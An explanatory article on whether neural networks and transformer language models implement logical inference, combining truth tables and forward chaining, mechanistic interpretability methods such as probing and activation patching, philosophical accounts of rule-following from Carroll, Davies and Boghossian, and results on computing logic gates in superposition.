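# Whether neural networks perform logical inference, and how modus ponens and the connectives can be located inside them

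## Logical inference and the parts of a transformer

Logical inference is the step from a set of premises to a conclusion that follows from them. Programmers wrote the rules for this step into older computer systems for logic, but a neural network starts without such rules. It computes its output through a long chain of simple arithmetic that uses a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next piece of a text, and they can solve many logic problems.

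A model that answers correctly may have carried out the inference, or it may have reached the answer in some other way, obeying a rule without implementing it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, try to find out which by examining and altering those computations. To do this, they need to know exactly what the inference is and which parts of the network could perform it.

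### Validity and the connectives

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can have false premises. For example, if all toasters are golden, and all golden things are time machines, then all toasters are time machines. This argument is valid even though its conclusion is absurd. An invalid argument can also consist entirely of true sentences. During John Paul II's papacy, one could have argued that all popes live in the Vatican, that John Paul II lives in the Vatican, and that he is therefore a pope. Every sentence was true, but the argument is invalid because another argument of the same form can have true premises and a false conclusion. All basketballs are round and the Earth is round, but the Earth is not a basketball. One such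 counterexample shows that the form is invalid, along with every argument that relies on it.

"Form" here means what remains of an argument after letters have replaced the words for particular things and properties, leaving words such as "all", "not" and "and". Other arguments guarantee their conclusions only because of what particular words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the example of Peter, who is the son of Greg's mother's brother and must therefore be Greg's cousin. This follows from the meaning of "cousin", so philosophers call it a material consequence rather than a formal one. The distinction matters when testing a language model because the model's training text contained a great deal about popes and cousins, so it may reach a right conclusion about them without using the argument's form. Experimenters therefore often replace the words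 with letters.

The connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then" modify or join whole statements. Classical propositional logic assumes that every statement is either true or false and not both (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Logic*). Under that assumption, a table showing the result for every combination of truth values defines a connective completely.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | A or B but not both (exclusive "or") | if A then B |
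|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | false | true |

The last column gives material implication, which is false only when A is true and B is false. It requires no causal link between the two statements. Newcomers tend to find the bottom two rows odd, because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true.

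The table also shows which cases an experiment has to include. "Or" and exclusive "or" differ only in the top row, so a test of which one a network computes must include problems in which A and B are both true. "And" and "or" differ only in the two middle rows.

Modus ponens is the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with an example: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it charges high fees; so only the rich will enrol. The table shows that the step is valid, because "if A then B" and "A" are both true only in the top row, where B is also true.

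Affirming the consequent infers "A" from "if A then B" and "B". The CAUL OER Collective's *Basic structural fallacies* warns that people often mistake it for modus ponens. Both premises are true in the first and third rows, but A is false in the third. For example, perhaps only the rich enrol because nobody else can afford to live in the town, even though the fees are low. The two arguments share the same conditional and differ only in which letter is the second premise. A network that had learned only that A and B go together would accept both, so the pair is a useful minimal test.

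Truth tables and rules of proof are two ways to give a connective its meaning. The proof-based approach defines "and" by the rules that A and B can each be inferred from "A and B", and that "A and B" can be inferred from A and B taken separately. An argument is then valid if a series of such steps leads from its premises to its conclusion. For many systems of logic, including the propositional logic used here, mathematicians have proved that both approaches accept exactly the same arguments. They still suggest different things to look for inside a network, either something that behaves like a table or a sequence of steps.

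### Horn rules and forward chaining

Much research on logic in neural networks uses a restricted kind of conditional called the Horn rule, named after the logician Alfred Horn. It has the form "if A1 and ... and An, then B", with any number of conditions and a single positive conclusion. "A and B imply C" is a Horn rule, but "A implies B or C" is not, because it leaves open which of the two conclusions holds. "A or B implies C" is not a Horn rule either, but it is equivalent to two Horn rules, "A implies C" and "B implies C".

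Horn rules permit a very simple procedure called forward chaining. Start with the known facts. Find every rule whose conditions are all among them, and add the conclusions of those rules to the facts. Repeat until a round adds nothing new. If $F_t$ is the set of established statements after $t$ rounds, then

$$F_{t+1} = F_t \cup \{B : \text{some rule has conclusion } B \text{ and all its conditions in } F_t\}.$$

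Suppose the facts are A and B, and the rules are "A and B imply C" and "C implies D". The established set starts as {A, B}. In the first round, the first rule adds C. The second rule does not apply yet, because C was not in the set when the round began. In the second round, the second rule adds D. A third round adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

Each addition applies modus ponens, after an "and" step if the rule has several conditions. The logical depth of a query is the number of rounds needed to settle it, so A, which was given, has depth 0, C has depth 1 and D has depth 2. Depth can differ from the number of rules. Ten rules whose conditions are all among the facts apply together in the first round, but ten rules in a chain, where each needs the conclusion of the one before, take ten rounds. A letter that never enters the set does not follow from the facts and rules. It is not necessarily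 false, although some experimenters treat it as false by convention.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The following prompt is short enough to trace through one. It is of a kind used in *A Implies B* (2024), a study by researchers at Purdue University and Google Research. The prompt contains two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", followed by the facts that A and D are true and B is false. It ends with the question of whether C is true.

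A few solved examples precede the problem, and each solution begins with the relevant fact. The model should therefore begin its answer with the letter A, for "A is true", and then give the rule and C. It has to do most of the reasoning before it writes that first letter, because it must find the rule that ends in C, look up the facts about A and B, and pick the one that is enough to satisfy the "or". The second rule and the fact about D are distractors.

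**Tokens.** The model first cuts the text into tokens, the units it works with. In this prompt, each word and each standalone letter is one token. The model then turns each token into a vector, which in models of this size is a list of a few thousand numbers.

**The residual stream.** The vector at each token position changes as it passes through the layers, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer as

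$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its contribution. (They leave out a rescaling step.) Because each component adds to the stream, an analyst can treat the final vector as a sum of contributions and ask which component supplied which part.

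**Attention heads.** An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query at position $t$ and the key at position $s$ together determine how much position $t$ takes from position $s$:

$$a_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

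Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds up the values $v_s$, each multiplied by its weight, and a fourth matrix writes the result into the stream at $t$. The queries and keys determine how much the head copies from each position, and the values are the information it copies.

Two heads in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with about nine billion weights, illustrate the difference. Head 11 of layer 19, at the position of the letter in the question, places on average more than 85% of its attention on the concluding letter of the matching rule. In the prompt above, it attends from the C in the question to the C that ends "A or B implies C". If the question names E, the query changes and the head attends to the other rule. Head 6 of layer 23 attends from the last position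 of the prompt mainly to the letter in the question, whichever letter that is, so its attention stays the same from prompt to prompt while the values it copies change.

In these models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The question comes last in the prompt, so what the model computes at the rules and facts can't depend on which letter the question names. The model can therefore select the relevant rule only at the question or after it.

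An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. In its basic form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are vectors of weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The layer can combine information already present at its position, but it cannot fetch information from other positions. It can combine "A is true" with "A or B implies C" only after attention heads have brought both to the same position.

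**Output scores.** After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the most probable continuation. In the example, the relevant number is the score of A minus the score of D, since D would be the right first letter if the question had named E.

### Reading and changing the activations

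A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers studying logic in language models repeatedly use four methods to examine activations, each to answer a different question.

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain a piece of information. A researcher runs many prompts of this kind through the model, records the residual stream at one layer for the letter in the question, and trains a simple classifier to predict from it whether, for example, that letter stands for a true statement. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the truth value can be read from the residual stream at that layer, though Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may not use it.

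Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. The researcher removes one attention head's contribution, or replaces it with its average over many prompts, and measures how much A's lead over D shrinks. A large drop shows that the model relied on the head for this prompt, but a small drop is harder to interpret because another head may perform the same function.

Activation patching answers whether a component carries a particular variable. It needs a counterfactual prompt, a copy of the original with one element changed. If the question names E instead of C, every other token stays as it was and the right first letter changes from A to D. The researcher runs both prompts, takes the activation of one head from the counterfactual run, inserts it into the original run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. With $M$ for the lead of A over D, a common measure of the effect is

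$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{original}}}{M_{\text{counterfactual}} - M_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose, for example, that the lead is 4 in the original run, −4 in the counterfactual run and −2 after the patch. The result is 0.75, so this one activation accounts for three quarters of the change from one answer to the other. A value near 0 would mean the patch made little difference.

The choice of counterfactual determines which variable the experiment tests. Changing the letter in the question tests for information about which rule is relevant, and swapping the truth values of A and B tests for information about the facts. Replacing "or" with "and" tests for the connective itself. Because B is false, the rule then no longer establishes whether C is true, and the right answer changes from "true" to "undetermined".

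Researchers also usually use patches of this kind to find circuits. A circuit is a small set of components, with the paths between them, that they claim produces a behaviour. To check that the set is sufficient, they replace all activations outside it with those from the counterfactual run and see whether the model still gives the original answer.

Researchers use steering to test whether changing a model's activations changes its output. They average the activations over prompts whose answer is "true", subtract the average over prompts whose answer is "undetermined", and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model processes a new prompt. Subtracting the vector instead, just before the model states the truth value of C, should push the model towards "undetermined" even though the facts and the rule establish that C is true.

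## What would count as implementing a rule of inference

Probing, ablation, patching and steering can show that part of a network contributes to a correct answer. Whether that part implements modus ponens depends on what it means to implement a rule, a question philosophers debated long before language models existed.

### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a conversation about one step in Euclid's geometry. The step has two premises, A and B, and a conclusion, Z:

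- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the conditional "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and it challenges Achilles to force it logically to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept the conditional too. The Tortoise agrees and has him write it down as premise C, but still does not accept Z. When Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C, the Tortoise replies that this is another conditional, which somebody might fail to see. Achilles writes that down as premise D. Months later he has recorded a thousand and one steps, with millions more to come.

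Z follows from A and B alone, and every conditional Achilles writes down is true. But each conditional only states that a step is permissible, and the Tortoise never takes the step. Once Achilles has written down C, "if A and B then Z", he has both the conditional and its condition, so the only step left is to apply modus ponens. D states this use of modus ponens as another premise, and the Tortoise would need to apply modus ponens again to use it.

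Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction with the same title as Carroll's dialogue, report that the dialogue drew no replies in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. On one reading, by the philosopher Peter Winch, learning to infer is "learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*).

To implement modus ponens, a network needs a process that leads from its states for "if A then B" and "A" to its state for "B". It could have such a process without containing any sentence that states the rule. It isn't enough for a language model to recite the definition of modus ponens or encode it in its activations, because the definition would be one more sentence for the model to reason from.

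### Davies's three grades of knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies asked what it would take for a neural network to know a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes the three grades of knowledge Davies distinguished and applies his account to language models.

Conformity is the weakest grade. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match what the rule prescribes, whatever produces them. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, and so conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog. The network may also conform to a rule about slitted and round pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule the network's outputs match, but the result would still describe only its behaviour.

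Explicit knowledge is the strongest grade. The system contains a representation of the rule and retrieves it when needed, as older expert systems did with their databases of rules. Carroll's regress shows that stored rules are not enough, because the system also needs a program that applies them. If modus ponens were only another entry in the database, the system would be like Carroll's Tortoise, holding the premises and the rule without drawing the conclusion.

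A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule is not written anywhere in it, but an internal structure causes all the transitions that the rule describes. Philosophers dispute whether "knowledge" is the right word for this, since the system need not have beliefs or the concepts to state the rule. Budding sets that dispute aside because the causal claim does not depend on it.

Davies laid down three conditions for tacit knowledge. The first is semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must represent something. For modus ponens, the inputs would represent premises and the outputs conclusions. The main condition is causal systematicity. When several transitions share a pattern, the system must contain one mechanism that "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". The remaining condition is syntactic structure, in a sense unrelated to grammar.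 All inputs of the relevant kind must share some physical property that makes them engage that mechanism. For modus ponens, the network's encodings of all conditionals would share this property.

### Two networks with the same answers

A thought experiment shows what causal systematicity adds to conformity. Two networks each receive one rule and one fact, such as "if K then R" and "K", and must output the letter that follows by modus ponens, or "nothing" if none does. Each rule uses two different letters of the alphabet, so there are 650 possible rules and, with 26 possible facts, 16,900 prompts. In 650 of these prompts, the fact matches the rule's condition and a conclusion follows.

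The table network has a separate unit for each of those 650 prompts. The unit for "if K then R" with "K" switches on for that prompt alone and makes the output R. If no unit switches on, the output is "nothing". The matching network has a single comparator, which checks whether the fact matches the letter after "if". If it does, the comparator produces a match signal that opens a path from the letter after "then" to the output. Both networks answer all 16,900 prompts correctly, so no set of prompts can distinguish them.

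Budding proposes intervening inside the network. Removing one unit from the table network changes one answer and leaves the other 649 intact, while removing the comparator from the matching network destroys all 650. But widespread damage is weak evidence of a rule on its own, because both networks have an output stage, and breaking it would ruin every answer. Budding also notes that units in trained networks often take part in several unrelated processes, so removing one could disturb many entries of a table.

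Activation patching separates the matching network from the table network more cleanly. We run each network on "if K then R" with "K", and then on "if B then T" with "G", where the right answer is "nothing". We then copy the match signal from the first run into the second. The matching network outputs T, because the signal encodes only that a match has occurred and the letter comes from the new rule. The table network has no match signal, so we copy the nearest equivalent, the active unit for "if K then R", and the network outputs R.

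This kind of experiment also answers an objection that W.V. Quine raised in 1970 to the linguist Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules guide a speaker when several sets of rules fit everything the speaker says. Interventions can distinguish between rules that predict the same behaviour but require different causal structures. More than one description may still fit the results, since researchers have proved that, under some definitions, an analyst can map the same network onto many algorithms.

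Real networks may fall between the two extremes, for example by having one mechanism for conditionals about letters and another for conditionals about the weather. Davies defined causal systematicity relative to a pattern, so anyone who claims to have found modus ponens in a network has to specify which conditionals the mechanism handles.

### Davies's objection and Budding's reply

Davies argued that connectionist networks, the neural networks that psychologists then used as models of the mind, had no tacit knowledge of rules because they lacked syntactic structure. These networks represent a thing by a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern changes with context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" produces a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism.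 In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Davies also argued that the ordinary conception of thought and inference supports a language of thought, a system of inner representations structured like sentences. He saw connectionism as opposed to such a system.

Budding replies that Davies's condition is too strict. Her weaker version only requires the network to map inputs with similar meanings to nearby vectors, which then cause similar processing. Language models do this, and she finds preliminary evidence of shared mechanisms in a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They edited the weights of one MLP layer in GPT-J, an early open language model, to change a single fact, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change largely carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged.

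Nearness in meaning is better for grouping statements of the same fact than for grouping instances of the same rule of inference. Paraphrases of a fact about the Eiffel Tower share a topic, but two instances of modus ponens need not. An argument about rain that affirms the consequent may also be closer in meaning to a valid argument about rain than to the same fallacy about geometry. The connectives raise the same difficulty. "And" and "or" occur in similar surroundings, so vectors based on those surroundings would tend to be close together, even though the network has to process the two words differently.

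A stronger reply to Davies would have been that a transformer gives each token a fixed starting vector. "If" therefore enters with the same vector in every prompt, apart from the position information that some models add, and context changes the vector only in later layers. Prompts that use the same word for the conditional thus share a property at the input, as Davies required. But this establishes very little, because the table network and the matching network could both start from those vectors. Whether a language model has tacit knowledge of modus ponens then depends on causal systematicity.

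The editing experiment does not establish causal systematicity for a rule of inference. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is like one entry in a table. If an edit carries over to many wordings of it, those wordings probably share a mechanism, but they would also share one in a table network whose units each responded to several wordings. To support a claim about modus ponens, an edit would have to carry over from one conditional to others with different contents. Budding is cautious even about facts, because the edits did not generalise perfectly and Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other locations worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the model had stored the fact.

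### Boghossian's Taking Condition

The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues in *What is inference?* (2012) that inference requires more than premises causing a conclusion. In his example of inference, a person wakes up, remembers that it rained, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. In a habitually depressed person, however, the thought "I am having so much fun" may directly cause the thought that there is much suffering in the world, without the person inferring one from the other. Boghossian's Taking Condition requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that.

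The condition would explain why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, even though it follows from them. Without the proof, an ordinary person cannot take the axioms to support it. The condition would also explain how a mathematician's inference differs from a scientist's. The mathematician takes the premises to guarantee the conclusion and would be troubled to learn that they only make it probable, whereas the scientist may have meant only that they make it probable.

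Boghossian recognises that it is hard to explain what it is to take premises to support a conclusion without restarting Carroll's regress. Suppose taking is a belief in the conditional "if these premises are true, the streets are wet". If the thinker uses this belief as a premise, it is Carroll's premise C again. If the belief only operates in the background, we have to explain how it differs from a premise. The difference seems to be that the thinker bases the conclusion on the premise, but basing is what we were trying to explain.

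Boghossian finds it more promising to treat inference as following a rule. This would explain why someone who can reason about rain can also reason from "if x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, then it has no Cauchy surface" while understanding hardly any of the words. But he finds a regress here too. To follow the rule "answer every email immediately", a person must understand the rule, notice that an email has arrived, and conclude that it needs an answer now, which is itself an inference. If every inference requires following a rule, and following a rule always requires an inference, a person could never start doing either.

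One way out of the regress is for a mechanism below awareness to carry the thinker from premises to conclusion. Boghossian grants that this may describe quick, automatic reasoning, but he denies that it captures conscious reasoning, in which people are aware, or can become aware, of why they move from one belief to another. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, disagree with him about how much taking requires, arguing that a thinker can implicitly take premises to support a conclusion through transitions guided by rules built into the architecture of the mind. This avoids the regress because the thinker does not have to consult the rule. In a language model, the trained weights would have to implement the rule, since the transformer design contains no rule of modus ponens before training.

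A network could implement modus ponens even if philosophers never agreed on what justifies using it. *Meaning and Justification* (Schechter and Enoch, 2006) treats modus ponens as a plausible candidate for a basic rule of inference, one at which justification might have to end.

Intervening on a network's activations can test whether it meets Davies's condition of causal systematicity, but does not settle whether it meets Boghossian's condition, which concerns conscious, voluntary reasoning by a person. A network could therefore have tacit knowledge of modus ponens without inferring anything in Boghossian's sense.

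### Three senses of locating a connective

Locating "or" in a network can mean finding a representation of the word. A probe might detect from the activations whether a prompt contains "or" or "and". This is easy because the two tokens start with different vectors, so a probe at the connective's position can succeed even on the input to the first layer.

Locating "or" in a network can also mean finding a component that computes its truth function. The component receives the truth values of A and B and outputs "true" unless both are false. It need not have any connection with the word "or". For example, a component might respond whenever a text is either in French or about law, and so compute an "or" of those two features, without the network ever using it to interpret an "or" in a prompt.

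In the remaining sense, implementing a connective means being disposed to infer by its rules. From "Anna or Ben is at home" and "Anna is not at home", a reasoner should conclude that Ben is. A component that computes the truth function of "or" cannot do this by itself, because it needs the truth value of "Ben is at home" as an input, and that is what the reasoner has to find out. Finding an "or" gate inside a network therefore doesn't explain how the network draws conclusions from a premise that contains "or".

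A disposition also has no location of its own. An experimenter can establish from a network's answers that it has the disposition, then look for the cause, which may be a single mechanism or a large lookup table. Boghossian makes a similar point about people when he objects that a disposition to reason in accordance with modus ponens can't explain itself.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests of whether a network implements a rule such as modus ponens. Experimenters can apply all five to the network's answers, but the two imaginary networks show why they should also look for the corresponding effects inside the network.

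A network that implements a rule of inference should use the same mechanism to apply it whatever the argument is about. Davies calls this causal systematicity, and the patch between the K–R and B–T prompts shows how to test for it. A signal taken from an argument about rain and patched into one about geometry should lead the network to the corresponding conclusion about geometry, without carrying over any content about rain.

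The mechanism must be sensitive to the connective. Replacing "or" with "and" in "A or B implies C" should change the answer about C when only one of A and B is true, but not when both are. A network that merely associated "and" with "undetermined" would wrongly change its answer when both are true.

Given "if A then B", modus ponens is the inference from A to B, and affirming the consequent is the invalid inference from B to A. A network that implements modus ponens has to distinguish these two directions. It might appear to do so when it is only moving from the letter mentioned first to the one mentioned second. "B if A" means the same as "if A then B" but reverses the order of the letters, so a good test includes both wordings.

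To reuse a rule in a chain, a network must use the conclusion of one step as a premise for the next. Given A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", it should reach C through B. An experimenter can test this by replacing the activation that carries B with one from a prompt where B does not follow. C should then disappear from the answer, whereas a network that had stored a direct link from A to C would still answer C. A transformer can run the same components again for the second step if it writes B down. Otherwise, the second step has to happen in a later layer with different weights, so the network needs a second copy of the mechanism.

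A network that implements a rule of inference should apply it whether or not the content is believable. This requirement follows from the definition of validity and fits Boghossian's condition, since someone who accepts a conclusion because it sounds plausible has not drawn it from the premises. The argument that all toasters are time machines should therefore engage the same mechanism as a sensible argument of the same form, and the network should reject an invalid argument even when its conclusion is true. Psychologists call the influence of believability on judgements of validity a content effect.

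## What networks can be built to compute: logic gates and forward chaining by design

Training can produce a mechanism for modus ponens only if some setting of the network's weights implements one. To find such settings, mathematicians and computer scientists have chosen weights by hand and proved what the resulting networks compute.

### Gates from threshold units

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They modelled a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or does not, and argued that networks of such units can compute any formula of propositional logic. In the version now common, each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. One unit is enough for each of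 these connectives:

| Connective | Weights | Threshold | Sum for (A, B) = (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1 | 3/2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| A or B | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| not A | −1, 0 | −1/2 | 0, 0, −1, −1 |
| if A then B | −1, 1 | −1/2 | 0, 1, −1, 0 |

The "and" and "or" units have the same weights and differ only in their thresholds. Like the "or" unit in the example of Anna and Ben, the unit for "if A then B" cannot draw an inference by itself. An "and" unit comes closer to modus ponens, because its output can serve as "B is established" if one input means "the rule 'if A then B' is among the premises" and the other means "A is established".

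No single threshold unit can compute exclusive "or". Suppose a unit has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and outputs 1 only when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so $\theta$ cannot be negative. It must output 1 when exactly one input is 1, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each exceed $\theta$. Their sum then exceeds $2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$, so the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, where exclusive "or" is false.

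A second layer removes the difficulty. Most modern networks replace the hard threshold with a smoother function such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Two ReLU neurons and a subtraction give exclusive "or" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$:

| x | y | ReLU(x+y) | ReLU(x+y−1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
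| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, computes "x and y". A network can compute every other connective of two statements from x, y and their AND by adding and subtracting. For example, "x or y" is x + y minus the AND, and "if x then y" is 1 − x plus the AND. Researchers who study how much logic fits into a network have therefore concentrated on AND.

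### Many ANDs in few neurons

A language model has to represent far more than two statements. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. The feature directions then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the other active features.

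Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked whether a network can also compute with more features than it has neurons. Their test case is a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of $m$ features. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand features. They found a much smaller design for sparse inputs, where only a few features are on at once.

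In this design, each neuron reads a random subset of the features. It adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so its output is 0 unless at least two features in its subset are on. To read off "A and B", the next layer averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons, and each feature has a one-in-ten chance of entering each subset. About 100 neurons then contain both A and B. If A and B are on and everything else is off, all 100 output 1, so their average is 1. If A and C are on but B is off, only the ten or so neurons that also contain C output 1, so the average is about 0.1. If C and D are on and A and B are off, only about one of the hundred neurons contains all four features, so the average is about 0.01. A threshold of one half separates the first case from the others.

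The same 10,000 neurons can serve all 499,500 pairs, because each pair has its own group of about 100 neurons and each neuron belongs to thousands of groups. But the design fails when too many features are on. If 100 of the 1,000 features are on, a typical neuron has ten active features in its subset, so the average over the group for A and B is about 9 even when both are off.

Hänni and colleagues give the requirement as about $m^{2/3}$ neurons in their abstract, but the figure in their theorems depends on the task. The table omits powers of $\log m$ and assumes a fixed error tolerance and a fixed number of active features.

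| Task | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|
| All pairs of m features, one neuron per pair | $m^2$ |
| All pairs, each input feature on its own coordinate | only powers of $\log m$ |
| All pairs, inputs already in superposition | $m^{1/2}$ |
| Many layers of gates, m gates in each | $m^{2/3}$ |

Computing many layers of gates takes more neurons because small errors in one layer's outputs become errors in the next layer's inputs. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every output to lie within a fixed distance of 0 or 1, and insert an extra layer after each layer of gates to shrink the errors. Separating true cases from false ones with a linear boundary would not be enough, because if the cases can lie arbitrarily close together on either side of it, there may be no MLP layer that makes the AND of two such features linearly separable. A chain of inferences faces the same problem, because each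 conclusion has to be accurate enough to serve as a premise for the next step.

These results describe what happens as $m$ grows very large, but the powers of $\log m$ matter at realistic sizes. The proof for inputs on separate coordinates uses a number of neurons proportional to $\log^8 m$. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that is about five million neurons for a thousand features, or about ten times the number of feature pairs. The 10,000-neuron example shows that a smaller layer can work on typical inputs, but the theorem does not guarantee that a layer of that size will work.

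Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs to compute $m'$ particular ANDs, chosen from all the possible pairs. The weights must encode which pairs were chosen, which takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. They also built a network that comes close to this bound, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. Computing all the pairs can take fewer neurons because it is one fixed task, and the choice of pair enters only through the readout, which Hänni and colleagues do not count.

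Storing $m'$ features can take as few as $\log m'$ neurons, far fewer than computing with them requires. But a layer of ten thousand neurons could compute millions of different ANDs, far too many for an analyst to find by giving each neuron a label.

The errors in such a layer also tend to occur together. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a vector must be for separate threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it, when $k$ of the $m$ features are on and their directions are random. With the threshold at 3/2 and $k$ small enough compared with $m$, the average number of wrong outputs falls to zero only above a width of about $16k \log m$. Half that width is enough to make every output correct with high probability. The two widths differ because gates share features. If a feature's direction overlaps strongly with those of the active features, its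 reading is too high in every gate that uses it. Such cases are rare, but each one adds many errors to the average.

Moving the threshold from 3/2 towards 2 cuts both widths to a quarter. Pairs with exactly one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, so false positives are the main risk. The higher threshold doubles the margin against them, and the required width is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

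Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents all the pairwise ANDs. The readout for "A and B" adds the activations of neurons to which A and B contribute with the same sign and subtracts the others. A linear probe could therefore find "A and B" in a network that was not trained to compute it and whose later layers did not use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may be why probes can also read the exclusive "or" of arbitrary features from language models.

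### Gates without a neuron of their own

Adler and Shavit's network computes an AND by sending both inputs to a shared set of neurons, which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) call a feature channel in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. In their simplest example, the inputs $x_3$ and $x_6$ both have weight 1 on neurons 4 and 10 and weight 0 elsewhere. Each of those neurons subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, which computes "$x_3$ AND $x_6$". Two channels may share some neurons, but not too many.

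To see whether training produces such channels, they trained a small network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The target was true whenever both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were on. The network spread the pairs over shared neurons, although it could have used one neuron for each pair and left eight spare. The pair $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, while $x_9$ and $x_{13}$ used 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 responded to four of the eight pairs.

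Because of this sharing, neuron 4's output does not distinguish $x_3$ with $x_{11}$, which makes the target true, from $x_3$ with $x_4$, which does not. The network as a whole can distinguish the two pairs because $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ have positive weights on the same six neurons, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ share only two. Other neurons, which count against the answer "true", respond mainly when one member of a pair is on without its partner.

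Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from the first layer's weights alone. They took the absolute values of the weights and paired each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. This almost always recovered every pair in networks of several sizes, provided the network had enough training data to learn the task. They also tried longer formulas built from ANDs of four inputs, and training errors began to accumulate once the formula had about as many ANDs as the network had hidden neurons.

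They suggest that gradient descent, the usual training method, is more likely to reach a shared code because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping channels than separate neurons. This conjecture would explain why the network shared neurons even when it had enough to keep the pairs separate.

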